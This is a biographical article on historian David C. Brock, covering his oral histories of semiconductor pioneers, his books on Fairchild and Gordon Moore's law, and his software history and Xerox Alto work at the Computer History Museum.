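# David C. Brock: Historian of Technology and Computer History Museum Curator

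## Training and oral history work at the Chemical Heritage Foundation

David C. Brock is a historian of technology who studies computing and microelectronics. He specialises in oral history, which uses planned interviews with people about their past work, recorded, transcribed and kept as sources for historians. He is director of curatorial affairs at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, and also runs its Software History Center, the museum's research and collecting group for software. His museum staff page, *David C. Brock*, also lists him as the Robert and Bette Finnigan Fellow. He came to the museum from the Chemical Heritage Foundation, a history-of-science institution in Philadelphia, where he had worked from 1999 or earlier until at least January 2016.

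Brock studied philosophy at Brown University, then sociology at Edinburgh, then the history of science and technology at Princeton, according to the announcement of the Software History Center (Computer History Museum, 2017). The biographical note at the front of the Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Haldor F.A. Topsøe* (1999), his interview with the founder of a Danish catalyst company, lists an M.Sc. in the sociology of scientific knowledge from Edinburgh (1992) and an M.A. in the history of science from Princeton (1995). The sociology of scientific knowledge examines how scientists come to accept a claim as true, which is reasonable preparation for asking engineers about old technical disputes. In 1999 Brock was a Ph.D. candidate at Princeton, and the byline of *Moore's Law* (Brock, 2016), a notice in the university's alumni magazine, puts him in the graduate class of 1997. The foundation's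 biographical notes from 2006 name the three universities but no degrees.

### A chemistry institution and the microchip

The University of Pennsylvania and the American Chemical Society launched the foundation in 1982 as the Center for the History of Chemistry. According to its successor, the Science History Institute, it became the Chemical Heritage Foundation in 1992 and took its present name in 2018, after a merger with the Life Sciences Foundation. Its founder, Arnold Thackray, was a historian of science with a Cambridge doctorate who taught at Pennsylvania for more than 25 years. He was the foundation's president for 25 years and later its chancellor. In an interview in Baykoucheva's *The Chemical Heritage Foundation*, Thackray said the idea took shape in the late 1970s. The chemical society's centenary had coincided with the American bicentennial in 1976, and chemists envied the history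 centre that the physicists already had.

Oral history was well established at the foundation before Brock arrived. James Bohning, a chemistry professor at Wilkes University, had developed the programme and directed it from 1990 to 1995, according to the Science History Institute. Brock's posts can be dated only roughly. He was associate historian at the time of the Topsøe transcript. The Chemical Heritage Foundation's *George B. Rathmann* (1999), an interview with the first chief executive of the biotechnology company Amgen, lists Brock as program manager for educational and historical services. He, Thackray and a colleague, Leo Slater, recorded that interview in September 1999, but the note on the interviewers was written later, since it mentions that Slater's term as a director ended in 2000. Brock still had the program manager's title in a transcript of interviews that ended in January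 2003. By 2006 he was a senior research fellow in the foundation's Center for Contemporary History and Policy, and in January 2016 he held the same rank in its Institute for Research.

Most of his later interviews there concern electronics, a field tied to chemistry because making transistors and microchips is largely a chemical process. A transistor is a small solid device, made of a semiconductor such as germanium or silicon, in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger current, so it can amplify a signal or act as a switch. A microchip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon containing many transistors and their connections, all made together. The Computer History Museum's *Great Moments in Semiconductor History* dates the transistor to 1947, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the integrated circuit to just over ten years later. To make either one, manufacturers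 grow a very pure crystal, slice it, heat the slices in furnaces so that traces of other elements diffuse into the surface, and etch patterns with acid. A little contamination at any step can ruin the device.

Donald Klein, a chemist who joined Bell Laboratories in 1958, described his work there to Brock by telephone in March 2006. The Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Donald L. Klein* (2006) covers etching, moisture and other contaminants, and a brainstorming session that Klein led in February 1966. His group wanted a better way to build the field-effect transistor, in which the voltage on an electrode called the gate controls the current. They made the gate from silicon heavily doped with another element, laid it over two insulating layers, and produced hundreds of working devices. Klein recalled that Bell's managers were slow to see the value of the method, while the rest of the industry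 adopted it quickly.

Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, was a chemist. Moore's law, which is named after him, is the observation that the number of components on a microchip doubles at a regular interval. In May 2005 the foundation marked the law's fortieth anniversary with a two-day symposium. The Science History Institute's *Moore's Law at 40* (2005) lists Moore on the closing panel with Harry Sello and Carver Mead, both of whom Brock was interviewing at length in those years.

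### Making an oral history

An oral history needs a witness and what *George B. Rathmann, Ph.D* (2004), from the University of California's Regional Oral History Office, calls a "well-informed interviewer", so the work begins with reading. In Copenhagen in 1999, Brock asked Topsøe about a comparison Topsøe had once made in print. Topsøe had written a study of the Danish economy around 1935 that traced each sector's inputs and outputs, and had likened it to the energy and material calculations that chemical engineers do routinely. Brock asked whether he had been conscious of the likeness at the time. Topsøe did not catch the question, so Brock put it more simply, and Topsøe answered at length about what numbers can and cannot capture about an economy.

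That session ran for two hours and 48 minutes. Afterwards the foundation prepared a transcript and sent it to Topsøe, whose release form includes a statement that he had read it. The title page is marked "With Subsequent Corrections and Additions", so the printed text is the version the speaker accepted and can differ from the recording. The form also transferred the rights to the foundation, which agreed to keep the tapes, the corrected transcript and any photographs. Interviewees could open the interview to everyone, let people read it but require permission to quote, or require permission even to read it. Any restrictions ended when the interviewee died. Topsøe's interview is open to everyone, and Julius Blank's became open when Blank died in 2011.

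Brock interviewed Julius Blank in Los Altos, California, on 20 March 2006. Blank was a mechanical engineer who in 1956 joined the laboratory of William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, and left the next year with seven colleagues to found Fairchild Semiconductor. In the Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Julius Blank* (2006), Brock starts with the household Blank was born into and moves forward job by job. His questions are short, and many ask how a thing worked, such as whether the crystal was pulled under a gas and how the rod was connected to the motor.

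Blank's first task for Shockley had been an elaborate machine for growing silicon crystals. He told Brock, "You really don't want to waste time with that". Brock replied that it was interesting as part of the Shockley experience and asked how big the machine was. Blank then explained the whole design. The machine was a double-walled steel tank with water between the walls. Heating wire around the radiation shields was to hold the silicon just below its melting point, while a separate tantalum element melted a puddle in the middle. The crystal would rise from the puddle without the melt touching the quartz crucible, which would have contaminated it with oxygen.

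The wire needed insulators that could withstand about 1,400 °C. Blank and his colleague Eugene Kleiner wanted aluminium oxide, which they knew from furnaces. Leo Valdez, a physicist from Bell Laboratories, insisted on sapphire because it was purer. They waited for the sapphire rods, cut them with diamond saws, and switched on the machine. The rods softened at working temperature, the wires sagged against the shield, and the circuit breakers tripped. The team rebuilt the machine with aluminium oxide and it ran well, but by then the laboratory had lost interest in it. Meanwhile, Blank and Kleiner had built a simpler crystal grower sooner than a commercial one would have arrived. A colleague, Dean Knapic, later used the same design at his own company, which sold silicon to Fairchild.

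A historian would have trouble finding this story elsewhere, because companies seldom publish accounts of machines they abandoned. It also adds some detail to the well-known departure of the eight. Blank said that Shockley travelled a good deal after winning the Nobel Prize and came back each time with new projects, so his staff could not finish the ones they thought important. The laboratory dropped this machine as soon as it worked, which fits that complaint.

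Blank's account does not prove this, though. California State University, Fullerton, warns on its own transcripts that an oral history gives events as the speaker recalls them and may contain statements that are not factual. In Blank's story he is right and Valdez is wrong, and Valdez is not among the people Brock is known to have interviewed. Elsewhere Blank called SAGE, an air-defence network of the 1950s, the precursor of the World Wide Web. His earlier employer, Western Electric, had built equipment for SAGE at a separate plant. The claim is an exaggeration, but Brock did not challenge it and asked about the wiring. The editorial matter also needs checking, because the list of contents dates Blank's enlistment to 1945, whereas in the interview he reported for duty in July 1943 and was wounded in December 1944.

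One remedy is to interview the same person again. Craig Addison interviewed Blank for the Computer History Museum two years after Brock did, and the resulting *Oral History of Julius Blank* (2008) gives the same sequence of early jobs: a factory in 1940 with college at night, then offices, then a machinist's training. This agreement shows that Blank's memory was consistent but not that it was accurate, since both accounts come from him. A second witness provides stronger evidence, and Brock had one in Victor Jones, who worked on the big crystal grower and, by Blank's account, explained why the sapphire failed. Brock interviewed Jones on 18 April 2006, four weeks after Blank.

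### Forty interviews and more

Max Liston, who designed instruments that identify gases and other substances by the infrared light they absorb, became director of engineering at Beckman Instruments, the parent company of the Shockley laboratory. The Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Max D. Liston* (2003) belongs to the Beckman Heritage Project, a group of interviews about the company and its founder, Arnold Beckman. Brock and Gerald Gallwas, who had spent thirty years in the company's medical diagnostics business, interviewed Liston in two sessions eleven months apart. The transcript covers his whole career and then, from page 57, returns to the early instruments and the gas analysers in more technical detail. Liston also discussed the resignation of Shockley's staff and the four-layer diode, a switching device. Blank raised the diode too, and thought Shockley had a fixation with it. The two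 men saw the laboratory from different positions and were interviewed four years apart, so their accounts together are better evidence than either alone that the diode mattered to the quarrel.

Brock interviewed Dov Frohman in three telephone calls in May and June 2006. At Intel, Frohman had invented the EPROM, a widely used memory chip that keeps its contents without power and that users can erase and reprogram. The Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Dov Frohman* (2006) traces the idea to his investigation of why another Intel memory chip was unstable. Moore had by then dropped Frohman's first project at the company, a study of assembling several chips together. The interview also covers the struggle inside Intel to get the EPROM made, Frohman's year of teaching in Ghana, and the founding of Intel's operations in Israel. A patent would give the EPROM's design and date but leave out the cancelled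 project and the troubleshooting, which explain how Frohman came to invent it.

According to the museum, Brock had conducted over a hundred oral histories by March 2017. SNAC's *Brock, David C*, an entry in a shared database of archival records, lists forty of them, from April 1999 to August 2007. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Klein interview, but it shows how his subjects changed. The first few were figures from chemistry, drugs and biotechnology, such as Topsøe and Rathmann. Makers of scientific instruments followed in 2002, and from 2004 most worked in semiconductors, including Andrew Grove and Craig Barrett, both chief executives of Intel. Moore and Jay Last, two of the Fairchild eight, were interviewed together in January 2006.

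Grants from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for the series that includes the Blank and Frohman interviews. According to the printed acknowledgement, its purpose was to document Moore's life and career, and both interviews close with the speaker's thoughts on him. The series is therefore likely to cover people who knew and worked with Moore more fully than his rivals. Witnesses in such projects could still be critical. Liston, interviewed for the project that bore Beckman's name, spoke of badly designed instruments at Beckman's company and of Beckman's reluctance to deal with problems.

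### The documentary films

Brock also helped turn this history into films for a general audience. The museum's 2017 announcement credits him as a writer and executive producer on several, including "Scientists You Must Know", "Arnold O. Beckman", "Gordon Moore" and "Moore's Law at 50". His role is clearest in the first. Penn Libraries' *Scientists you must know* describes a 59-minute television documentary, narrated by Ashley Judd, that the foundation published in 2014. Brock wrote it with Thackray and the director, Glenn Holsten, and appears on screen. It interweaves the lives of Beckman, Moore and George Rosenkranz, a chemist known for work on birth control. The foundation also used the title for a series of short films. One is about Moore, and *MOORE, Gordon E* (2013), a history page from the Spanish engineering association COIT, dates it to July 2013. These films are admiring portraits,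 and the foundation was once called the Beckman Center for the History of Chemistry, so the transcripts are better evidence.

The foundation and the Computer History Museum in Mountain View marked the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's law together. The museum's *Moore's Law @ 50* lists the programme for 17 April 2015. Brock and Thackray were to discuss their new biography of Moore in the morning. The programme also included a commemorative film over lunch and the Silicon Valley premiere of a 13-minute video of Moore speaking about the law. Brock was to chair the afternoon panel with Carver Mead and the former Intel executive William Davidow, both of whom he had already interviewed for the foundation. He was on the museum's staff within two years.

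## Books and articles on the microchip and Gordon Moore

Brock's first publications on the microchip came out in 2006, the year he interviewed Blank, Klein and Frohman. IsisCB, an online index of work in the history of science, lists only one earlier article, a 1998 piece he wrote with M. Norton Wise on the culture of quantum chaos. Most of the later entries are about semiconductors.

### The first book and the articles with Lécuyer

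The Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Understanding Moore's Law* (2006) came out of the foundation's 2005 symposium. It prints the talks, including Moore's, and the 1965 article in which he first stated the law. Brock edited the book, according to a biographical note from the Science History Institute. IsisCB lists three chapters by him: one on semiconductor electronics up to 1965, one on the origins of Moore's article, and one reflecting on the law. In his own chapter, Moore noted that the industry's revenue had grown a hundredfold during Intel's existence. He thought revenue understated the industry's growth and preferred to count the transistors it had shipped.

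That same year, Brock began publishing with Christophe Lécuyer, a historian with a Stanford doctorate who also worked at the foundation. In *The Materiality of Microelectronics*, Lécuyer and Brock (2006) complained that most histories of the field followed the physicists and electrical engineers who designed new devices and neglected the people who made the materials, many of them chemists, metallurgists and mechanical engineers. They asked how far new devices depended on better crystals, and whether skill in growing crystals decided which firms succeeded.

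Its first case is Gordon Teal, a chemist at Bell Laboratories. Early transistors used germanium cut from ingots made up of many crystals. Teal wanted to grow single, very pure crystals, but Shockley, who led the semiconductor research group, saw little advantage in the extra expense. In the autumn of 1948, a mechanical engineer named John Little happened to need a thin germanium rod. Teal offered to make it, and the two men built a machine that slowly drew a single crystal out of molten germanium. Teal gave the new material to Shockley's group, where the physicist Richard Haynes used it to repeat an earlier measurement of how long the charge carriers that make a transistor work survived in germanium. They lasted about 140 microseconds, up from about 10, and Shockley changed his mind.

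Texas Instruments hired Teal in 1952 and used crystals grown by his methods to make the first commercial silicon transistor. At his own laboratory, Shockley tried to improve on Teal's methods with an elaborate crystal grower, which Blank later described to Brock. Lécuyer and Brock say this effort failed and helped break up the firm, though Blank said the machine eventually worked. Either way, the laboratory ended up using Teal's method to grow its crystals.

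The evidence is strongest for Bell and Texas Instruments, where better crystals preceded the devices. It is weaker for Fairchild. Sheldon Roberts, the firm's metallurgist, built a cheaper and simpler version of Teal's machine, and Lécuyer and Brock themselves call Fairchild's approach "good enough". The firm's two great inventions, the planar transistor and the microchip, depended on the oxide layer that forms on any silicon exposed to oxygen, and researchers at Bell had already discovered its most useful properties. Fairchild needed good crystals, but other firms had them too, so they do not explain why Fairchild made these inventions first.

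IsisCB lists two more articles that the two historians wrote together, both from 2009. One is on high-tech manufacturing and the other is on ion implantation, a way of adding impurities to silicon by firing charged atoms into it. Brock also wrote a white paper, *Patterning the World*, on the light-sensitive coatings that manufacturers use to print circuits. The Science History Institute's *Oral history interview with Gordon E. Moore and Jay T. Last* mentions it in a note on the interviewers. In 2012 he published an overview of early microcircuits with David Laws, the Computer History Museum's semiconductor curator, and a solo article on Beckman, Shockley and the automation movement of the 1950s.

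In *The Material History of Digital Electronics*, Brock and Lécuyer (2010) expanded the emphasis on materials into three "logics" to explain early Fairchild. Material logic is the way silicon and the tools for working it hindered the engineers' plans or opened new possibilities. Competitive logic is the pressure to improve manufacturing, because a better process gave higher yields, lower costs and new devices. Market logic is the way large groups of customers, first military and then commercial, opened up as chips became cheaper and more powerful. The scheme includes the rivals and buyers that an account of materials alone would leave out. Brock and Lécuyer later used it to explain the silicon-gate transistor, the type that Klein's group had built at Bell.

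### Makers of the Microchip

*Makers of the Microchip*, by Lécuyer and Brock, is a documentary history of Fairchild's first few years. MIT Press published it in 2010, and a paperback followed in 2022. The book opens with an overview of the company. The main part reproduces 34 documents or groups of entries in facsimile, with interpretive essays. They range from a letter of June 1957 seeking backers to a memorandum of December 1961. An appendix explains the technology of the period.

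Eighteen of the book's 34 documents are by Jay Last, who also wrote the foreword, while Moore has two and Robert Noyce, another of the founders, has one. Lécuyer and Brock had good reason to favour Last, because he kept a notebook of the problems, schedules and tasks discussed at weekly meetings, which they put at the centre of the book. But Last left Fairchild early in 1961, believing that its marketing department opposed microchips, and a collection built around his papers is likely to show the laboratory better than the sales office. The final document, by Robert Graham, dates from after Last's departure. When Lécuyer and Brock interviewed Moore and Last in January 2006, they went through a notebook with them to prompt their memories.

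One of the shortest documents, and one of the most important, is an entry that fills pages 3 and 4 of the Swiss-born physicist Jean Hoerni's patent notebook. On 1 December 1957, two months after the company's founding, Hoerni described there a new way to make transistors. Noyce signed the entry as a witness.

A transistor of that time consisted of three layers of silicon. Impurities gave some layers a surplus of electrons (n-type) and others a shortage (p-type). The transistor's electrical activity takes place at the boundaries between the layers, called p-n junctions. In the most advanced silicon design, the mesa transistor, the layers formed a tiny plateau with the edges of the junctions exposed on its sides. Michael Riordan, a historian of physics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* that a speck of dust or a drop of moisture there could disrupt the device.

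Manufacturers already used silicon dioxide as a stencil. They grew a thin layer of it on the wafer, etched small openings in it, and let impurities diffuse through them into the silicon. Then they stripped the oxide off because they believed the process had left it dirty. Hoerni proposed leaving it on as what he called "an integrant part of the device," which would protect the junctions from contamination.

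The planar process works because impurity atoms that enter through an opening in the oxide spread sideways almost as readily as downwards. The junction they form therefore curves back up and meets the surface a few micrometres beyond the edge of the opening, where the oxide already covers it. The finished transistor is flat, hence the name planar, and its junctions are never exposed.

Fairchild did nothing with the idea for more than a year. Hoerni's transistor needed four masks, the photographic plates that carry the patterns, and the company's camera could produce only three. Mesa transistors were already difficult to make, and Fairchild had an order from IBM for a hundred of them at $150 each, which it delivered in the summer of 1958. Then customers began to report failures, which a technician traced to particles trapped inside the metal cans. Workers began tapping the cans with pencil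 erasers to find the faulty transistors.

On 14 January 1959 Hoerni had his notebook pages typed up and sent to the company's patent lawyer. Last improvised a fourth mask in February, and in March Hoerni showed his colleagues a working planar transistor. It leaked less reverse current than a mesa transistor, in some cases only a hundredth as much. At first only a few in every hundred worked, but the yield improved, and Fairchild began selling planar transistors in April 1960.

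The microchip came from another use of the same silicon dioxide layer, which is an excellent insulator. On 23 January 1959 Noyce wrote in his own notebook that metal strips laid on top of the oxide could connect several devices on one piece of silicon, touching the silicon only through openings in the oxide. To isolate neighbouring devices electrically, he suggested putting extra p-n junctions between them, which let current through in only one direction. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had thought of putting a whole circuit on one piece of semiconductor the previous summer, but his prototype used separate wires for its connections, whereas Noyce's version could be printed. A group under Last turned it into a product, and Fairchild launched its first microchips in March 1961.

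Many histories of Fairchild say that Hoerni revived his idea to cure the failing transistors. Laws (2013), in *Invention of the Planar Integrated Circuit*, checked this against Moore's notebook and found that Moore did not identify the cause of the failures until July 1959, six months after Hoerni had written to the lawyer. Laws concludes that the notebooks do not establish what prompted Hoerni to return to the idea. Riordan says that Hoerni was annoyed because the company had put another group's transistor into production before his, and set out to build a better one. Riordan also dates the first worries about reliability to late 1958 and early 1959. If those dates are right, Hoerni could have known that the mesa transistors were unreliable before anyone knew why, and the usual story would be wrong only in its details.

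In 2006, Lécuyer and Brock had dated the planar process to 1959 and called it a "startling discovery" that the oxide protected the junctions. Experiments in 1959 did establish this, but the notebook shows that Hoerni had predicted it in 1957.

### Moore's law and the biography

*Moore's Law*, by Thackray, Brock and the British journalist Rachel Jones, is a biography of more than 500 pages. Basic Books published it in May 2015, a few weeks after the law's fiftieth anniversary. It begins with the arrival of Moore's family in California in the nineteenth century and follows him through Fairchild and Intel to his philanthropy.

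The law began with a short article that Moore wrote for the trade magazine *Electronics* in 1965, when he was Fairchild's director of research. His graph had only four data points. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, he observed that the number of transistors a manufacturer could economically put on a chip had doubled in each of the previous four years. He projected that if this continued, the number would reach 65,000 in 1975. That implies a starting point of about 64, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. In 1975 Moore found that the industry had kept up, and he reduced the future rate to a doubling every two years. At that rate, the number would have grown only 32-fold in a decade, from 64 to about 2,000.

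In 1965, Moore first predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Two reviews of the biography misstate this prediction. Physics World gives the 1965 interval as 18 to 24 months, and Kirkus Reviews says Moore predicted that computing power would double every two years.

The word "economically" is central to the argument. In his obituary of Moore, *In Memoriam*, Brock (2023) explains that Moore saw chip-making as a kind of chemical printing that could keep improving for decades if firms invested enough money and effort. Smaller transistors would let firms fit more on each chip and lower the cost of electronics. The doubling was the pace that would bring firms the greatest economic benefit. On this reading, the law always depended on continued investment.

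Thackray, Brock and Jones drew on numerous interviews, Moore's notes and professional records, personal papers, industry data and news accounts, according to Ram Devanathan, a materials scientist who reviewed the book for the Materials Research Society. Kirkus says the book rests largely on oral history transcripts, of the kind Brock had been making for years. The publisher advertises "unparalleled access" to Moore, his family and his contemporaries. Devanathan describes the three writers as an academic, a historian of technology and a journalist, which suggests what each brought to the book but not who wrote which chapter.

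The most useful review of the biography is *Who is Gordon Moore*, by the economist Shane Greenstein. As he relates the book's account, Moore never set out to state a law, and hardly anyone noticed the 1965 article. Moore returned to the subject in 1975 and gave speeches about it. Carver Mead of Caltech supplied the name, and the law became a forecast that the whole industry could use to coordinate its work. In this account, Moore worked out why the trend should continue, helped to create the manufacturing methods behind it, and then spread the idea. In his obituary of Moore, Brock adds that as Intel's chairman Moore led the effort that produced a shared technology roadmap for the American semiconductor industry. The roadmap later included foreign partners, and Brock says that chipmakers and their suppliers used it "to explicitly maintain Moore's Law".

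Most reviewers liked the book. Devanathan admired its explanations of how manufacturers grow crystals, add impurities and etch circuits, and called its portrait of the Moores' humility and frugality absorbing. In *Technology and Culture*, the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi described it as "a thorough narrative" and placed it among the celebrations of the anniversary. Kirkus found it admiring and richly detailed but too long.

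Greenstein thought that the three biographers had resisted hagiography, although they had several reasons to flatter Moore. He cooperated with the authorised biography, his foundation had paid for many of the interviews about him, and Thackray and Brock had both worked on admiring films about him. Their Moore is a laconic man who avoided conflict even when a colleague's mistakes were plain, and who left the public role to others. Their access helped them avoid flattery, because people who had worked with Moore for decades knew his weaknesses, and the biographers could check his memory against his notebooks.

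Greenstein's main complaint was that the book tells only Intel's side of how the company won and profited from its monopoly in microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculating. In his view, it says too little about how the monopoly shaped the personal computer market, allowed Grove to push computer makers around, and drew government attention. He also found the book weaker on Intel in the 1990s than on its early years. Access to Moore and his circle would tend to produce a bias toward Intel's side, since computer makers and competitors had a different story to tell. The biography is therefore more reliable on Moore's character and work in the laboratory than on Intel's power over its customers.

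### Lécuyer's later account

Lécuyer (2020) later argued, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, that Moore designed his law to push his engineers, sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and beat other firms. Intel could keep to the law's schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines in time, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up the national and international roadmaps, which fixed the direction and pace of everyone's work. According to Lécuyer, Moore's successors managed the roadmaps just as skilfully, which helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

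Lécuyer and Brock agree that the trend needed deliberate effort and that the roadmaps were part of it, but they differ in emphasis. Brock's obituary describes the roadmap as a way for an industry to cooperate, while Lécuyer argues that it also helped Intel against its competitors. Lécuyer gives some of the credit to a series of Intel executives, whereas the biography, as a life of Moore, focuses on him. Brock had also studied the roadmaps with Hyungsub Choi, and they presented preliminary results at a conference in 2009, six years before the biography came out.

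The sharpest disagreement is over what Moore intended. Greenstein took from the biography that Moore "merely observed" a trend, while Lécuyer says that Moore designed a tool. The 1965 article attracted little notice, and Moore did not revise its forecast for ten years, which suggests that it was not much of a tool at first. But Moore was predicting a great future for the kind of chip his employer made, and by Brock's account he had been making that case in print since 1963. He may have begun with an honest forecast that also suited Fairchild, and later come to use it as a management tool at Intel. The roadmaps, which are the best evidence for Lécuyer's view, date from decades after the forecast.

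Mollick (2006) raises a difficulty for both accounts. People often call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms set their production targets by it and then cite the results as proof that it holds. Mollick thought such praise "curiously out of place" beside the law's actual performance. Part of the problem is that Moore himself changed the doubling interval from one year to two, and a law is easier to keep when its interval can be revised. The growth is still real, but this weakens the claim that Moore or his forecast set its pace.

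## Software history and curatorial work at the Computer History Museum

Brock joined the Computer History Museum in 2016. The Chemical Heritage Foundation still listed him as a fellow that January, and by 4 October he was writing for the museum's blog. *Slide Logic* (Brock, 2016), his essay there on the forerunners of PowerPoint, cites a telephone call he made for the research on 15 July. On 1 March 2017 the museum announced its Software History Center, with Brock as director.

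### The Software History Center

The center was the research part of a $20 million software initiative, according to the Computer History Museum. The initiative also included an education programme called DesignCodeBuild and *Make Software: Change the World!*, an exhibition about seven widely used applications. The exhibition cost $7 million and had opened that January.

Brock worked with two curators, Hansen Hsu and Al Kossow. Hsu had tested software at Apple from 1999 to 2005, then earned a doctorate at Cornell with a dissertation on the outside programmers who write for Apple's machines. Kossow had spent thirty years in the computer industry and created bitsavers.org, a large online archive of old software and manuals. He looked after the museum's software collection and recovered data from its old tapes and disks.

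Brock explained the center's approach in *Core 2017*, the Computer History Museum's magazine. A program is a text, a process that happens when a machine runs it, and the result of decisions people made, and each of these has to be preserved separately. Programmers write and read the text, called source code, which a computer usually has to translate into its own instructions before running it. A historian with only the source code can study how the programmers solved a problem but cannot see how the program looked or how quickly it responded. A working copy on disk is useless without a machine that can read the disk. A historian can learn little from either about why the programmers chose one design over another.

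The disks and tapes also decay. In 2017 the museum had well over a hundred thousand floppy disks of personal computer software, and its staff had built two workstations to copy them. The tools came from digital forensics, which investigators first developed for criminal cases. Brock wrote that no institution had yet worked out the best way to preserve and interpret software, and he expected the center to make mistakes.

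The center collects source code, films old programs running on restored machines, and records oral histories. By 2017 the museum had the source code of Photoshop 1.0, MacPaint and an early version of Microsoft Word for Windows, and it published code on its blog with commentary by the curators. Brock wanted to add ordinary programs that represented a type, a period or a region. Without them, historians would have little idea what most software was like.

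For the films, the museum records people who know a program well, often its authors, using and discussing it on original hardware. The Computer History Museum's *Software History Center* page calls this "software in action". An emulator, which makes a modern computer behave like an old one, is a cheaper way to run an old program. Kossow thought emulators of the Xerox Alto ran at the right speed but could not reproduce the glow of its screen or the noise of its disk drive.

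The center's early oral histories included interviews with Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, and Larry Tesler, who created cut and paste. Brock later interviewed Ken Thompson in partnership with the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Thompson and Dennis Ritchie had created the Unix operating system at Bell Laboratories in 1969. According to the Computer History Museum's *Reaching New Audiences* (2024), the interview covers programming languages, operating systems and Belle, the champion chess computer that Thompson built with Joe Condon.

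### The Xerox Alto

The Alto was a personal computer that Xerox introduced in 1973 at its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). It fitted under a desk and served one person, at a time when most computers filled a room and were shared by many people. It had a mouse, overlapping windows and a screen the size of a sheet of paper. A network called Ethernet soon linked the Altos to one another and to printers.

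Kossow began restoring two Altos in March 2017. In Jabloner (2017), *Restoring Yesterday's "Computer System of Tomorrow"*, he described about two months of steady work to the museum's director of digital collections. The foam filters had crumbled, many capacitors needed replacing, and damp had corroded the copper coils in one monitor. Picture tubes for the Alto had been out of production for about 15 years, so he fitted the best used ones he had, and one screen was dimmer than the other. The machines in the films are therefore partly reconstructions. Kossow kept no logbook because he was working on four machines at once, so the interview is useful evidence of what he changed.

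Brock moderated a public demonstration of the Alto at the Computer History Museum on 10 November 2017. The museum's *Yesterday's Computer of Tomorrow* lists the former PARC staff who took part. Charles Simonyi and Tom Malloy showed Bravo, a word processor that displayed a page as it would print. Bob Sproull showed two drawing programs, Doug Brotz showed an email program, and Dan Ingalls showed the programming language Smalltalk. John Shoch surveyed the Alto's other achievements.

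Brock opened the evening by joking that the hardware and software were forty years old, the experimenters were forty years older, and nothing could go wrong. One of the two Altos had already failed with a disk error (McLellan, 2017, *The Alto*), but the other ran without trouble all evening. McLellan dates the event to 10 December, which must be wrong because he published his account on 21 November. The museum's catalogue record of the recording confirms that the event took place in November.

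McLellan also recounts that some researchers' spouses used the Alto to write their doctoral theses in Bravo. When one of them submitted the two copies that Stanford required, a librarian insisted on knowing which was the original, although both had come from the same printer. The story is an old memory that makes the Alto look good, so it may not be fully reliable.

The event was partly a celebration, and the museum had reason to please its guests. Its 2024 report lists Simonyi, and Shoch with his wife, among donors who had given between $1 million and $5 million over the years. The demonstrations are still strong evidence of what the programs could do, because the audience saw them work, but weaker evidence of how ordinary office workers found using them. The museum has also recorded an oral history with Lucy Suchman, a sociologist who worked at PARC for 22 years and is known for criticizing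 how engineers think about people and machines.

Brock wrote about the Alto again for its fiftieth anniversary in *50 Years Later, We're Still Living in the Xerox Alto's World*, which IEEE Spectrum printed in March 2023. He objected to histories of technology that move from one remarkable individual to the next. "Innovation is the work of groups, of communities," he wrote.

Brock's evidence begins in the 1960s, before PARC existed, when the American defence department's research agency, ARPA, paid for computing research at a small number of universities and firms. People there came to share a vision of interactive, networked, personal computers. Xerox controlled at least 90 per cent of the American photocopying market and could afford a new laboratory, PARC. Bob Taylor, who helped lead its computer science group, recruited heavily from the ARPA community. The Alto's ideas spread as people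 left PARC. Tesler went to Apple and Simonyi to Microsoft, where he worked on turning Bravo into Word, while other PARC researchers founded Adobe.

Individual decisions still mattered. Alan Kay wanted a portable computer for children and adults, but he agreed to spend most of his group's annual budget on the desk-bound machine that Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker proposed. Had he refused, the Alto might have come later or looked different. Brock would reply that all three men came from the same community and already wanted much the same thing. His argument is strongest on what happened after 1979, when Xerox owned the technology but other companies made it the standard. Brock co-wrote a long biography of one man, so his emphasis on community is striking, but it fits his earlier work with Lécuyer on the neglected people who made semiconductor materials.

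The essay is also relevant to their disagreement over Moore's law. The Alto needed a lot of expensive memory to draw its screen, and its designers used new Intel chips because they expected the price to fall steeply within ten years. So by about 1972, engineers outside the chip industry were designing products around the trend. Brock does not say whether these engineers had read Moore's article.

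### The recovered files from PARC

Two months after the essay, the museum opened an archive of nearly 150,000 files from PARC's computers of the 1970s and 1980s. They take up only about four gigabytes and include programs, email and documents on subjects from typography to chip design. In *A Backup of Historical Proportions*, Brock (2023) traced how the files had survived.

PARC's researchers originally backed up their work on large reels of magnetic tape. In the early 1990s, after moving to commercial computers, they copied the data to small tape cassettes and threw the reels away. In 2003 PARC researcher Dan Swinehart asked Kossow, then an engineer at Apple, to move everything to DVDs. Kossow also copied almost 15,000 files about the Alto to a separate CD. He joined the museum's staff in 2006, and PARC donated the CD in 2011 with permission to make it public.

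By then the files were in formats that nobody used. In 2013 Paul McJones, a retired software engineer, wrote a program that converted Bravo documents into web pages and the Alto's print files into PDFs. The museum put the Alto files online the following year. McJones then signed a confidentiality agreement so he could work at PARC on the remaining sixteen or so DVDs. He identified personal files to leave out, and PARC's researchers and lawyers reviewed the rest. Many of the later documents came from a different word processor, Tioga, and stayed unreadable until Josh Dersch, who had written an Alto emulator, worked out how to convert them.

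The archive has gaps. In 2023 the Smalltalk files were missing because Cincom, a company that still sells Smalltalk software, was reviewing them. Brock also did not know whether PARC had kept any backups from the 1990s. A subject's absence from the archive therefore does not prove that PARC did no work on it.

The archive holds records that people made while the work was going on. Brock came across Interscript, a PARC project that was new to him, in one small directory. It followed Interpress, a language that let any computer describe a printed page to any printer. Xerox accepted Interpress as a company standard but expected to take years to introduce it. Two of its creators, Chuck Geschke and John Warnock, left in 1982 to found Adobe, where they developed a similar language, PostScript. Those who stayed at PARC tried to create a comparable language, Interscript, for documents that people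 were still editing.

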